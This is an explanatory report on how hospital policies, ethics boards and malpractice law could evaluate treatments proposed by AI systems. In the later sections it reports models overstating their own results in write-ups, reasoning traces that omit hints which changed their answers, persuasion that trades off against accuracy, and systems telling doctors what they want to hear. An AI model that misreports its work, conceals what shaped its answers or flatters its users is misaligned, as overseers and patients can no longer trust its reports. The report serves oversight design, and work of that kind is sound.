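A doctor can prescribe adalimumab off-label for Castleman disease, and a surgeon can try a new operation with ordinary instruments, without approval from the FDA or an IRB. The US and Canada have no formal system for evaluating new operations unless the surgeons present them as research or use a regulated drug or device (Roberts, Zygun and colleagues, 2019, *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation of surgical innovations*). The Belmont Report left oversight of innovative treatment to medical practice committees. Some hospitals have written policies that provide part of this oversight, but the main legal control is malpractice law, which applies only after a patient is harmed.

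### How hospitals review innovative treatment

Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, offers its doctors an IRB's opinion on treatments that are not research. Under its document *Innovative Therapy and Diagnosis*, the doctor writes a letter explaining the patient's situation, why standard treatments are unsuitable, and why the plan is innovative care rather than a pilot study. A division chair or another knowledgeable physician also signs the letter. One of the IRB's chairs can then approve the treatment without a meeting.

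The approval covers one patient. The doctor can ask in writing to treat two more, and must report the results after treating the third patient. The IRB's office may then allow up to ten patients in total. The doctor must report any serious harm within 24 hours and the outcome within a year. Evaluating the treatment systematically requires a research protocol. Anyone who wants to keep using it must ask the chief medical officer or a hospital committee to accept it as standard care.

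This procedure would suit many AI-proposed uses of old drugs. It excludes "common, accepted" off-label uses, but adalimumab for Castleman disease was neither common nor accepted. The procedure also benefits doctors, who can publish the results with a statement that the IRB reviewed the treatment. But the review is voluntary, so a doctor who expects a refusal can skip it.

The *Innovative Therapy Guidelines* (2025) of Jackson Health System, a public hospital network in Miami, list the Boston group's policy among their references and repeat some of its wording, but at Jackson, executives make the decision. The doctor first takes the evidence to a department head, who decides whether the plan is innovative care or research. If it is innovative care, the doctor sends a co-signed letter to the chief medical officer and the chief financial officer, who must approve the treatment before anyone schedules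 it. They consider the risks to the patient, whether the team can handle complications, and the financial and public risks to the hospital. They may consult the IRB but don't have to. The policy is meant for very few patients, usually one and no more than three.

An AI ranking alone would probably not satisfy Jackson's policy, which calls for evidence from elsewhere that the treatment may work. Laboratory results like those for adalimumab might be enough. The policy's weak point is that a doctor needs the chief medical officer's written approval to publish the results, so the hospital could keep a bad outcome private.

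Boston Children's Hospital developed a third procedure after a newly arrived fetal surgeon wanted to start a program there. *Research or innovation?*, an interview-based article, describes how it works:

1. The doctor writes a summary of the case, the plan and the reasons for it.
2. Two colleagues with no part in the case review the plan and write down whether they find it reasonable. They can come from outside the hospital.
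3. The doctor writes a consent document for this particular treatment, which the family can take home and think about.
4. The department and division chairs approve the treatment and monitor the outcome.
5. The research compliance office files the records. If it notices that a doctor has done the same procedure two or more times, it asks whether the doctor wants to submit a research protocol.

The last step is a simple way to notice when individual treatments are becoming a series, at least within one hospital. But this procedure is also voluntary. Susan Kornetsky, the hospital's director of clinical research compliance, said that some physicians submitted reports and others did not, even though the hospital had spent about two years working to gain their support.

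Review doesn't necessarily discourage surgeons from innovating. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, department chairs approve innovations and the hospital tracks the outcomes. *Oversight in Surgical Innovation* (Gupta, Muskens and colleagues, 2018) reports that many surgeons there found the policy easy to use and said it encouraged them to innovate.

Gupta and colleagues suggest matching the reviewers to the problem. Fellow specialists are best placed to judge weak evidence or an uncertain balance of risks. If the patient is unconscious or the surgeon has a financial interest, a wider committee with ethicists and lawyers should review the case. An AI-proposed treatment for a dying patient could easily need both kinds of review.

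### The IDEAL stages for new operations

Hospital policies deal with a treatment's first few patients, while the IDEAL framework covers an operation from the first patient to long-term use. Surgeons and researchers developed the framework at meetings in Oxford and published it in 2009. The table combines the questions in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) with the recommendations that Roberts and colleagues summarize.

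| Stage | Main question | What surgeons should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | Tell the hospital, and report the result even if the operation fails |
| 2a. Development | Is the technique stable enough for others to copy? | Register a plan, then record every patient and every change in technique |
| 2b. Exploration | Have surgeons settled the questions that could spoil a randomized trial? | Collect data on everyone who has the operation |
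| 3. Assessment | How does it compare with current practice? | Run a randomized trial if possible |
| 4. Long-term study | Are there rare or late harms? | Keep a registry |

The 2019 update also calls for laboratory, animal or simulation studies before the first patient, if they could reveal avoidable risks.

Reporting failed operations is especially important when an AI system proposed them, because the system may suggest the same operation to other surgeons. Hirst and colleagues recognize that surgeons may not want to publicize a failure that could get them sued. They suggest legal protection like that given to accident investigations in the transport industry.

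The IDEAL framework is sensible, but surgeons often ignore it. Papadia (2026), in *The Pioneer, the Reprimand, and the Surgical Innovation Framework We Ignored*, summarizes a review he co-wrote of unusual weight-loss operations. Of the 52 studies published after IDEAL appeared, only six reported registering a trial in advance. The whole review, which went back to 2000, covered more than 10,000 patients who had undergone new kinds of intestinal bypass. The median delay between the first operation and the published paper was five years. An AI system that relied on published papers could keep recommending a harmful operation during that delay.

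### How often do surgeons seek review?

The best direct evidence comes from a small, old survey. In 2000 and 2001, researchers sent questionnaires to the surgeons who had written 59 articles describing innovative operations, and 21 replied. Fourteen said their work was research, but only six had gone to an IRB beforehand. Only seven had mentioned in the consent form that the operation was innovative. Two-thirds opposed government regulation of such operations. The replies show that some surgeons skipped IRB review for work they themselves considered research, but there were too few replies to show how common this was.

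In a larger survey, *Defining Innovation in Neurosurgery* (Zaki, Cote and colleagues, 2018) asked neurosurgeons, three-quarters of them in Europe, to judge 11 invented cases. About 1,500 received the survey and 355 completed it. In one case, a surgeon injected a modified virus into the space left by a brain tumor, hoping to provoke an immune attack on the remaining cancer. Ninety percent called this innovative, and 78% thought it unethical to go ahead without approval from an IRB or innovation committee. The other 22% disagreed or were neutral, which is worrying because a surgeon in the United States would normally need the FDA's permission as well as this local approval.

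Few of the neurosurgeons considered a new material for patching the brain's lining innovative, though no patient had received it. Most still thought its use required approval. Under a policy of reporting "innovations", surgeons could therefore fail to report a risky treatment because it looks routine.

### The Macchiarini windpipes

In June 2011, the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini gave a patient at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm a synthetic windpipe seeded with stem cells. Two more patients followed. *The Macchiarini case*, a timeline by his university, Karolinska Institutet, records that the second patient died a few months after surgery and the first in January 2014. The third died later. The hospital stopped the operations in 2013 and did not extend his contract as a surgeon, but he continued to operate in Russia, and his university department had approved his work there.

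Region Stockholm's official inquiry, *The Macchiarini case* (2016), concluded that the patients had not been in immediate danger of dying, that the scientific basis for the transplants was inadequate, and that the operations should have had ethical review. Sweden already had a law requiring such review for research on people (Grant, *Swedish Research Council*), but nobody had applied for it. The inquiry also found that only one of the three patients had signed a consent form. An expert panel later found misconduct in all six papers it examined, which had described the transplants as successful (Akst, *Swedish Ethics Review Board*). A Swedish appeals court convicted Macchiarini of gross assault in 2023.

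In the United States, the windpipe would have needed FDA authorization because it was a new product. But the case also shows a weakness in hospital policies that cap the number of patients. Macchiarini treated three patients in Stockholm, which is within the usual limits at both Mass General Brigham and Jackson. Requiring a report after each patient would have helped only if someone else had checked it, because he was publishing favorable accounts of operations that had gone badly. A hospital needs an independent doctor to examine the first patient before the surgeon operates on a second.

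### Malpractice and AI advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient has to show that the doctor's treatment fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury.

In 2019, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this rule to AI advice. They considered eight scenarios, which differed in whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its recommendation was right for the patient, and whether the doctor followed that recommendation.

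| AI system recommends | Doctor's response | If the system is right | If the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | No injury, no liability | Injury, but no liability |
| Standard care | Rejects it | Injury and probable liability | No injury, no liability |
| Non-standard care | Follows it | No injury, no liability | Injury and probable liability |
| Non-standard care | Rejects it | Injury, but no liability | No injury, no liability |

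The doctor is probably liable in only two scenarios. In both, she gave non-standard care that harmed the patient, and the AI system's advice doesn't protect her. If she ignores a correct but unusual suggestion and the patient is harmed, she is probably not liable, because she provided standard care. MedTech Dive's coverage of the article reported the professors' concern that doctors would use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do. Gerke still called that the safest approach in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025).

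The scenarios assume that a standard treatment is available, but the Castleman patient's doctors had little standard treatment left to depart from. If adalimumab had failed, his family would also have struggled to prove that the drug, not the disease, had killed him. A doctor who replaces a treatment that usually works faces a greater risk of being sued.

US courts also tend to protect a doctor who follows a practice that a respectable minority of doctors accept. This could help the oncologist who prescribed venetoclax for Steve Brown, since some major cancer centers already used it for his disease. The first doctor to try a drug for a disease would get less protection.

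Hospitals and AI developers may also be liable. A hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence, and sometimes for that of independent doctors it presents as its own. A patient might also argue that the hospital chose an AI system carelessly. Suing the developer is harder, because most courts have treated medical software as advice to a doctor rather than as a defective product. But developers can accept responsibility by contract. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes.

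### What mock jurors think

Courts have had few chances to decide how AI advice affects a doctor's liability, so researchers have surveyed potential jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analyzed the answers of 1,356. Most of the others had failed comprehension questions, but including them did not change the results.

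Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or a non-standard dose of 4,500 milligrams. The doctor either followed or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher scores suggest a lower risk of liability.

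Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new groups, including German physicians. German courts usually appoint a medical expert to advise them, so physicians' opinions carry great weight there.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
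|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | About 6.1 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Participants seemed to find following the AI system's advice to give non-standard care at least as reasonable as rejecting it. In 2020, doctors who gave the non-standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the system had recommended it, while giving the standard dose raised scores by 0.68 points. Both effects were much smaller in 2023, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. German adults, a third group in the later study, rated following and rejecting non-standard advice about equally.

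The results weaken the claim that jurors will automatically punish a doctor for taking unusual advice from an AI system. But participants scored reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, and they didn't hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. In both experiments, the hospital used the system routinely, and participants in the 2020 experiment were told that it had all the necessary regulatory approvals. A doctor who followed a general chatbot might get much less sympathy.

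Experiments on diagnosis suggest that verdicts can depend on what jurors know about an AI system's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which mock jurors sided with the patient half the time when both the radiologist and an AI system had missed a brain bleed. The share fell to a third when the researchers told jurors how often the system's negative results were wrong. No one could give jurors a comparable figure for an untried treatment.

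How the doctor uses the system also matters. In a related study that Penn State announced in March 2026, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI system had flagged. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice with AI assistance than after a single reading, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). A doctor considering an AI-proposed drug might likewise benefit from recording a second, careful assessment, though nobody has tested this for treatments.

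### Does liability discourage useful proposals?

The risk of liability probably influences doctors' use of AI-proposed treatments to some extent, because doctors respond to what they fear a court might do. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Medicine* quotes one psychiatrist who asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Doctors who share that fear may dismiss the unusual suggestions that make an AI system most valuable.

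Some caution is still useful, since most untested treatments that a computer ranks highest may not work. A doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to look for laboratory evidence, ask a colleague and write down her reasoning. The law also puts the most pressure on doctors whose patients have a good standard treatment available, and those patients have the most to lose from a failed experiment.

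A bigger problem is that malpractice law misses many harms. Neither an ordinary cardiologist nor a dead patient's family could easily have noticed the harm that CAST revealed. Doctors who prescribed those heart rhythm drugs were also following common practice, which would normally have protected them from liability. If 40 doctors give the same AI-proposed drug to one patient each, a lawsuit over one death is unlikely to reveal that the drug is dangerous.

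English law gives innovators somewhat more room. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that the opinion must have a logical basis. Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) that a standard based only on custom would expose innovators to liability even when their methods were better on average. *Bolitho* allows a court to find that customary practice is out of date. But the first doctor to use an AI-proposed drug may struggle to find a body of opinion that supports it.

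The advertising executive Maurice Saatchi tried to change this with a Medical Innovation Bill in the House of Lords. It would have protected doctors from negligence claims if they followed certain steps before departing from standard treatment, including consulting qualified colleagues. Critics said that the law already protected responsible innovation and that the bill could shield reckless doctors. It failed in 2015. A later bill became law in 2016, after Parliament had removed its protection against negligence claims. The law still included a power to create a register of innovative treatments, which Hirst and colleagues thought could record first uses of new operations. Such a register would arguably help patients more than the original plan, since other doctors could learn from failures.

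### What should the patient know?

Gupta and colleagues say that a surgeon should tell the patient that a procedure is innovative, what evidence supports it and how much experience the surgeon has with it. The hospital policies add costs, risks, benefits and alternatives. For an AI-proposed drug, a doctor could put this into practice by explaining:

- whether anyone has taken the drug for this disease, and what happened to them;
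- which evidence comes from patients, which from a laboratory and which only from a computer's prediction;
- what else the patient could do, including joining a trial or choosing palliative care;
- what the AI system contributed, and who checked it;
- how the doctor will watch for harm, and when she would stop the treatment;
- whether the developer will receive the patient's data.

Berz argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces the doctor's judgment or makes up for a lack of expertise. They don't need to understand how the software works. A patient should also be told if the system is known to perform worse for people like her. The ranking was a fairly small part of the case for adalimumab because the laboratory work also pointed to TNF. If a ranking were the only reason to try a drug, not telling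 the patient about it would seriously mislead her.

Desperate patients may hear more hope than the doctor intends. Zaki and colleagues warn that severely ill neurosurgical patients can be easy to persuade, because they want to try anything and their illness may impair their judgment. Patients are also more likely to have read about Joseph Coates's recovery than about people an AI-suggested drug did not help. A score such as 0.83 makes this worse because it looks like an 83% chance of success.

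A doctor can give a rough estimate clearly. If a drug has a 7% chance of working, and would save 40% of patients if it did, she could say that about three in 100 people like this patient might be saved. She should add that the estimate is partly a guess. It would also help to give the patient a document to take home and a chance to talk with a doctor who has no stake in the treatment.

Mass General Brigham and Jackson both tell doctors not to use the word "research" on consent forms for innovative treatment. Leaving it out is accurate, but patients also learn from that word that nobody yet knows whether a treatment works. Without it, doctors need to state plainly on the form that the treatment is untested.

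## How can an ethics board judge a proposal its members cannot check?

An ethics board can judge an AI-proposed treatment without understanding how the system arrived at it, though members have to rely much more on outside tests and cautious dosing than on the system's explanation. IRB members already vote on studies outside their fields, but the investigator can usually explain the idea to them. When a model has designed a virus, even the doctor who wants to use it may not know why the model produced that design.

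### Who sits on an IRB and what it must decide

The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires an IRB to have at least five members with varying backgrounds, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A cardiologist, a nurse, a pharmacist, a lawyer and a retired teacher could meet these requirements even if none had worked with phages or machine learning.

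The board may invite outside experts to help, but those experts cannot vote. Members with a conflicting interest cannot take part in a review, except to provide information. If a hospital's only phage specialist is also the doctor making the request, the board may have no voting member with the expertise to check the proposal.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), members can approve a study only if they find that it minimizes the risks to subjects and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge it may produce. When appropriate, the study must also include a plan for monitoring safety. To weigh the benefits, members need a rough idea of how likely the treatment is to work, but they don't have to be confident that it will.

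Under the regulation, boards should also not count as research risks the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results. If an IRB were reviewing a trial of adalimumab in 20 people with Castleman disease, for example, it should not count the danger that a success would lead doctors elsewhere to trust the program's other suggestions too much.

### How boards handle ordinary proposals

Different boards often disagree about the same study. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed three studies that each went to between 12 and 20 English committees.

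| Study | Committees | Favorable | Provisional | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbs for recurrent urinary infections | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Sleep boxes for newborns | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The first two rows probably make the committees look harsher than they are, because members knew they were taking part in an exercise and could not question the researchers. In the third study, the committees thought they were doing an ordinary review, and the table shows their decisions after the researchers had answered questions. All three committees that refused objected to enrolling babies by default unless their parents opted out, an ethical disagreement that more scientific expertise would not have settled.

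The committees also worried about different things. They raised 130 issues about the herbal study, but only eight of these came up in more than half the committees. On average, those eight made up 23% of the issues a committee raised, a lower level of agreement than in the other two studies. Trace and Kolstoe think this was probably because the herbal treatment was contentious. An AI-designed treatment could easily divide committees just as much.

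Boards may also concentrate on what they know best. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* reports that some researchers found boards paid much more attention to some criteria, such as informed consent, than to others. A clear consent form is valuable, but a board that concentrates on consent could still approve a dangerous dose.

*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that neither the FDA nor OHRP had assessed how well IRBs protect people. The two agencies oversee about 2,300 boards. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and OHRP about seven. The FDA found its most serious class of violation in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 42% of its own. OHRP considers its inspections more thorough,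 and most of them followed a complaint or some other specific concern. Some of the boards it faulted had approved research without enough information about the risks.

In 2009, GAO reported that its investigators had submitted a study of a fictitious medical device to three independent IRBs, boards with no ties to the institutions doing the research. The device was a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen. Two boards rejected the study and the third approved it. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it matters more now because independent boards reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. According to GAO, FDA figures from 2024 showed that independent boards made up less than 5% of the boards the FDA had selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

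### What happened with TGN1412

A 2006 trial in London shows that a treatment can pass review and still be extremely dangerous. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that the German company TeGenero had developed for leukemia and autoimmune diseases. It activated immune cells called T cells by binding to CD28, a protein on their surface. The UK medicines regulator and a research ethics committee approved its first trial in people. The starting dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys, which seemed very cautious.

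On March 13, staff gave the drug to six healthy men and a placebo to two others, starting the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes, all six men on the drug had headaches, nausea and falling blood pressure as their immune systems released large amounts of cytokines. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but one later lost toes and parts of his fingers.

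The regulator's investigators found no contamination or dosing error to explain the reaction, and the drug itself had caused it. Scientists later found that the monkeys had been a poor guide because some of their T cells lacked the CD28 that the equivalent human cells carried. The dose was also far less cautious than it looked. Later calculations suggested it was enough to occupy about 90% of the CD28 on the men's T cells.

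An ethics committee could hardly have discovered the difference between monkey and human T cells. But its members did not need to know immunology to ask why six men should receive a new drug before anyone had seen how the first man reacted. Waiting two hours after the first dose would probably have spared the other five.

An expert group chaired by the scientist Gordon Duff reported to the UK government that December. It advised regulators to consult independent specialists before approving trials of high-risk products. It also recommended giving such products to one person first and waiting a suitable time before dosing the next. It wanted developers choosing a starting dose to consider the smallest amount likely to have any effect in humans, as well as the largest amount that had not harmed animals. A Russian company later tested the same antibody, starting at a dose about 1,000 times lower,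 without a similar disaster.

### What the guidance on AI covers

IRBs now have some guidance on AI, but it mostly covers AI as a tool within a study. One example is the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from the Harvard-affiliated MRCT Center and WCG, a company that runs independent IRBs. It suggests seven initial questions for a board, including whether the activity is research, what the AI is for and whether anyone has analyzed its risks. Further questions cover topics such as privacy, bias and human oversight.

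The framework distinguishes two uses of AI in research. An AI system can be the intervention under study, or directly influence it, as when software helps doctors make decisions about participants. Or it can help administer the research, for example by finding recruits or transcribing interviews. A program that suggested adalimumab fits neither category well, because its role ended before the trial began and the intervention is an ordinary arthritis drug.

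Some of the framework's questions would still help, such as what the program's limitations are, how its developer validated it and how well anyone can explain its output. The framework has no questions about whether the proposed treatment makes biological sense or how a first patient should receive it, but it does advise boards to consult outsiders on unfamiliar issues.

Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, propose matching review to an AI project's stage of maturity and its potential effect on people. This works well for software, but a mature program can propose a treatment that nobody has tried, so for an AI-proposed drug, the board should also consider how much testing the drug has had.

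Eto and colleagues also argue that AI shifts risk from individual research subjects to the larger populations that AI-driven decisions affect. That seems right, but it conflicts with the regulation against IRBs counting long-range effects. Someone else, such as the FDA or the developer, would have to watch for the harm a flawed ranking could cause across many hospitals.

CenterWatch, a clinical trials publisher, notes that institutional review boards have no AI-specific federal regulations and suggests having an AI expert available for complex studies. For a proposed drug, a specialist in the disease would often be more useful. An AI expert can judge whether the developer tested the program properly, but an immunologist is more likely to notice that monkeys are the wrong animal for testing the drug.

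### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied how people can choose between experts whose work they cannot evaluate. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, identified five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments each expert gives;
- how many other experts agree;
- what qualified people think of the experts, including their credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
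- the experts' past record.

Goldman considered a novice who hears from two rival experts. An IRB may hear from only one side, so it will sometimes have to find someone to argue against the proposal. Goldman's five kinds of evidence also work differently when the supposed expert is an AI system.

Goldman called a statement "esoteric" if only people in the field can tell whether it is true. Much of an expert's argument consists of such statements, so novices can rarely judge it directly. They can still notice whether one of two experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman was more doubtful about judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they answer, since a well-coached witness can do both without knowing much. Chatbots answer almost any objection quickly and smoothly, so these signs are even weaker evidence of their expertise.

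A second expert's agreement supports the first expert's claim only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Agreement from a hundred such followers adds no support to his claim.

Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of working, and that a model recommends 80% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. Its recommendation raises the odds eightfold, from 1 in 10 to 47%. The value of a second model's agreement depends on how independent it is:

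| Second model that also recommends the drug | Chance that the drug works |
|---|---|
| Makes its mistakes independently, with the same error rates | 88% |
| Agrees with 95% of the first model's correct recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones | 55% |
| Agrees equally often whether the first is right or wrong | 47% |

Models trained on much the same papers and websites may be closer to the bottom rows than the top one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked at random from three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them. Three chatbots that endorse the same drug should therefore count for little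 more than one.

Human experts also share training and textbooks, as the cardiologists who prescribed the drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did. But a board can ask a specialist whether she has examined the patient's laboratory results herself or is repeating the consensus.

A doctor's license means that other doctors have watched her work and tested her knowledge. An AI system's closest equivalents are scores on medical tests and, for some products, FDA clearance. Most test scores measure how well a system answers questions whose answers are already known, but no one yet knows whether an untried drug will work. FDA clearance covers only a particular use. Credentials can therefore help a board rule out a poor system, but they are weak evidence for any particular new treatment it proposes.

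Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits had unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests still works well for AI proposals, because a board can ask who built the system, who makes the drug and who would profit if the treatment succeeded. But an AI system can also be biased without anyone intending it. It may favor drugs with more published research, or give a hopeful doctor the answer he seems to want. A board can ask for the doctor's exact prompt, then have someone ask the same system for the best case against the treatment.

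Goldman thought an expert's past record might be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust them. Laypeople cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when she makes it, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether she was right. Goldman also argued that a doctor who repeatedly picks one drug out of thousands and sees the patient recover is unlikely to be guessing. AI systems can earn trust this way too, but few have had enough of their proposals for new treatments tested.

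Some philosophers doubt that novices can use such evidence without the expertise they lack. For instance, telling whether two models are independent takes some technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to relying on Goldman's list alone, but a board can avoid part of the problem by arranging tests whose results its members can understand.

### Why a convincing explanation is weak support

An AI system's explanation helps a board judge a proposal only if good proposals come with noticeably better explanations than bad ones. Suppose a system can write a convincing case for 98% of treatments that work and 95% of those that don't. If a board initially gave a treatment a 10% chance of working, reading a convincing case for it should raise that estimate to only about 10.3%.

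Recent research suggests that an AI could persuade a board even when its claims are inaccurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier Hackenburg study, with nearly 77,000 people, found that techniques that made models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make them less accurate. Neither study tested IRB members, who may be more skeptical than the public. But a board that hears only the case for a treatment is in a similar position to the people in these experiments.

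AI systems can also misreport their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a method for training AI as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch AI could detect this because it had measured the gains itself, whereas a hospital ethics board usually sees only the write-up.

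Even an accurate argument may not reveal why the system made its choice. The MRCT Center's framework warns that the step-by-step reasoning some models show may be incomplete or may not reflect how they reached an answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned it only 25% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a board cannot easily tell whether they do.

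The explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check.

### Checking the parts of a proposal

A board can ask the doctor to divide the proposal into separate claims, then find someone to check each one. For adalimumab, the list might look like this:

| Claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| The patient has Castleman disease | A second pathologist |
| His immune cells make too much TNF | An outside laboratory |
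| Adalimumab blocks TNF | Anyone who reads the drug's label |
| The drug is safe enough with his other medicines | A pharmacist |
| He has no better treatment or trial available | A Castleman specialist with no stake in the case |
| Blocking TNF will control his disease | Nobody, until a patient tries it |

After these checks, most of the remaining uncertainty is in the last row. Members can then debate whether this patient should take that risk, a question they are qualified to discuss.

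The method catches false claims more reliably than omissions. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the claims behind the heart rhythm drugs were true, but the drugs still killed people. So the board should also ask a specialist what the list leaves out.

### Testing on the patient's own cells or bacteria

The obvious way to test a designed phage is to see whether it kills the patient's bacteria, as was done in the laboratory with Radical Numerics' phages. A board can make such a test more convincing by having an independent laboratory run it. The laboratory could receive coded tubes, some with the new phage and others with a natural phage or plain fluid, and report its results before learning which tubes held which. Board members can understand these results without knowing anything about genome models.

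Doctors can sometimes test cancer drugs on a patient's own cells before choosing a treatment. Kornauth and colleagues (2022) tested many drugs on cells from people with advanced blood cancers and treated 56 patients according to the results. For 54% of them, the disease stayed under control at least 1.3 times as long as it had on their previous treatment. That is encouraging, because later treatments usually work for less time than earlier ones. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the cell tests helped.

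A laboratory test can also give false reassurance. After the TGN1412 trial, British scientists mixed the antibody with human blood cells in solution and saw little reaction. When they fixed the antibody to a plastic surface, the cells released large amounts of cytokines. A board should therefore ask whether the same kind of test has ever detected a known danger.

### Scoring the system's past proposals

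Boards can use Goldman's idea of a track record only if developers write down their predictions before the results come in. Each entry needs a date, the model version and the predicted chance of success. The record also has to include proposals that failed and those that nobody tested, so that a developer can't advertise two famous recoveries and leave out 50 failures.

The Brier score penalizes overconfidence. It is the average squared difference between the stated chance of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower scores are better. If three of a system's ten proposals work, the system would score 0.46 if it had given each an 80% chance and 0.21 if it had given each a 30% chance. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the overconfident system's score.

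A short track record leaves a lot of doubt about how often a system's proposals work. If six of 20 tested proposals worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. A new version of the system may perform differently, and a good record in cancer is weak evidence that it will do well with infections. Even so, a board would learn more from 20 honestly recorded results than from a long explanation.

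### Do non-experts judge better after hearing both sides?

A board can also ask a skeptical specialist, or a second AI system, to argue against the proposal. In most tests of this approach, known as debate, two debaters who can see a story argue for different answers to a question about it, and a human judge who has not read the story picks an answer.

In an early study, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short written arguments for two competing answers and found that this did not improve their accuracy. Longer exchanges worked better in a study by Michael and colleagues (2023), in which human debaters argued over several rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they could question only one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

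In a study by Khan and colleagues (2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after hearing two AIs debate, 78% after hearing from a single AI adviser and 60% with no help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Persuasive skill, which is dangerous in a single AI adviser, may therefore be useful when another AI argues the opposite case.

The debaters in these tests could quote the story, which contained the answer, and the software confirmed that their quotations were real. No such text exists for an untested drug. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had weaker AI models judge debates between stronger ones. Debate reliably beat a single adviser, but its advantage over having the judge answer alone was much less consistent when the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

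A 2025 experiment by Rahman and colleagues came closer to medicine by having people judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI adviser or two that disagreed. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but those claims already had well-supported answers. Debate would probably help a board most with the checkable parts of a proposal, such as whether a cited paper found what the doctor says it did. A librarian or pharmacist could confirm any quotations from the paper.

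Two AI debaters may also overlook the same danger. A human specialist is therefore a better opponent when one is available, especially someone who treats the disease and gains nothing from the decision.

### Starting small

When nobody can predict what a treatment will do, limiting the first exposure may be the best protection. A doctor can start with a fraction of the planned dose and wait long enough to see the likely reactions. If there are several patients, she can treat them one at a time. The board can set stopping conditions in advance, so that a hopeful doctor doesn't have to decide in the middle of a crisis.

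Suppose the rule is to stop a treatment if two of the first six patients are seriously harmed. If the true risk of serious harm is 40%, the rule will stop the treatment 77% of the time. If the risk is only 5%, the rule will mistakenly stop the treatment about 3% of the time. But if the risk is 15%, the rule will fail to stop the treatment 78% of the time. Such a rule usually stops very dangerous treatments, but detecting a moderate risk requires more patients or better laboratory evidence.

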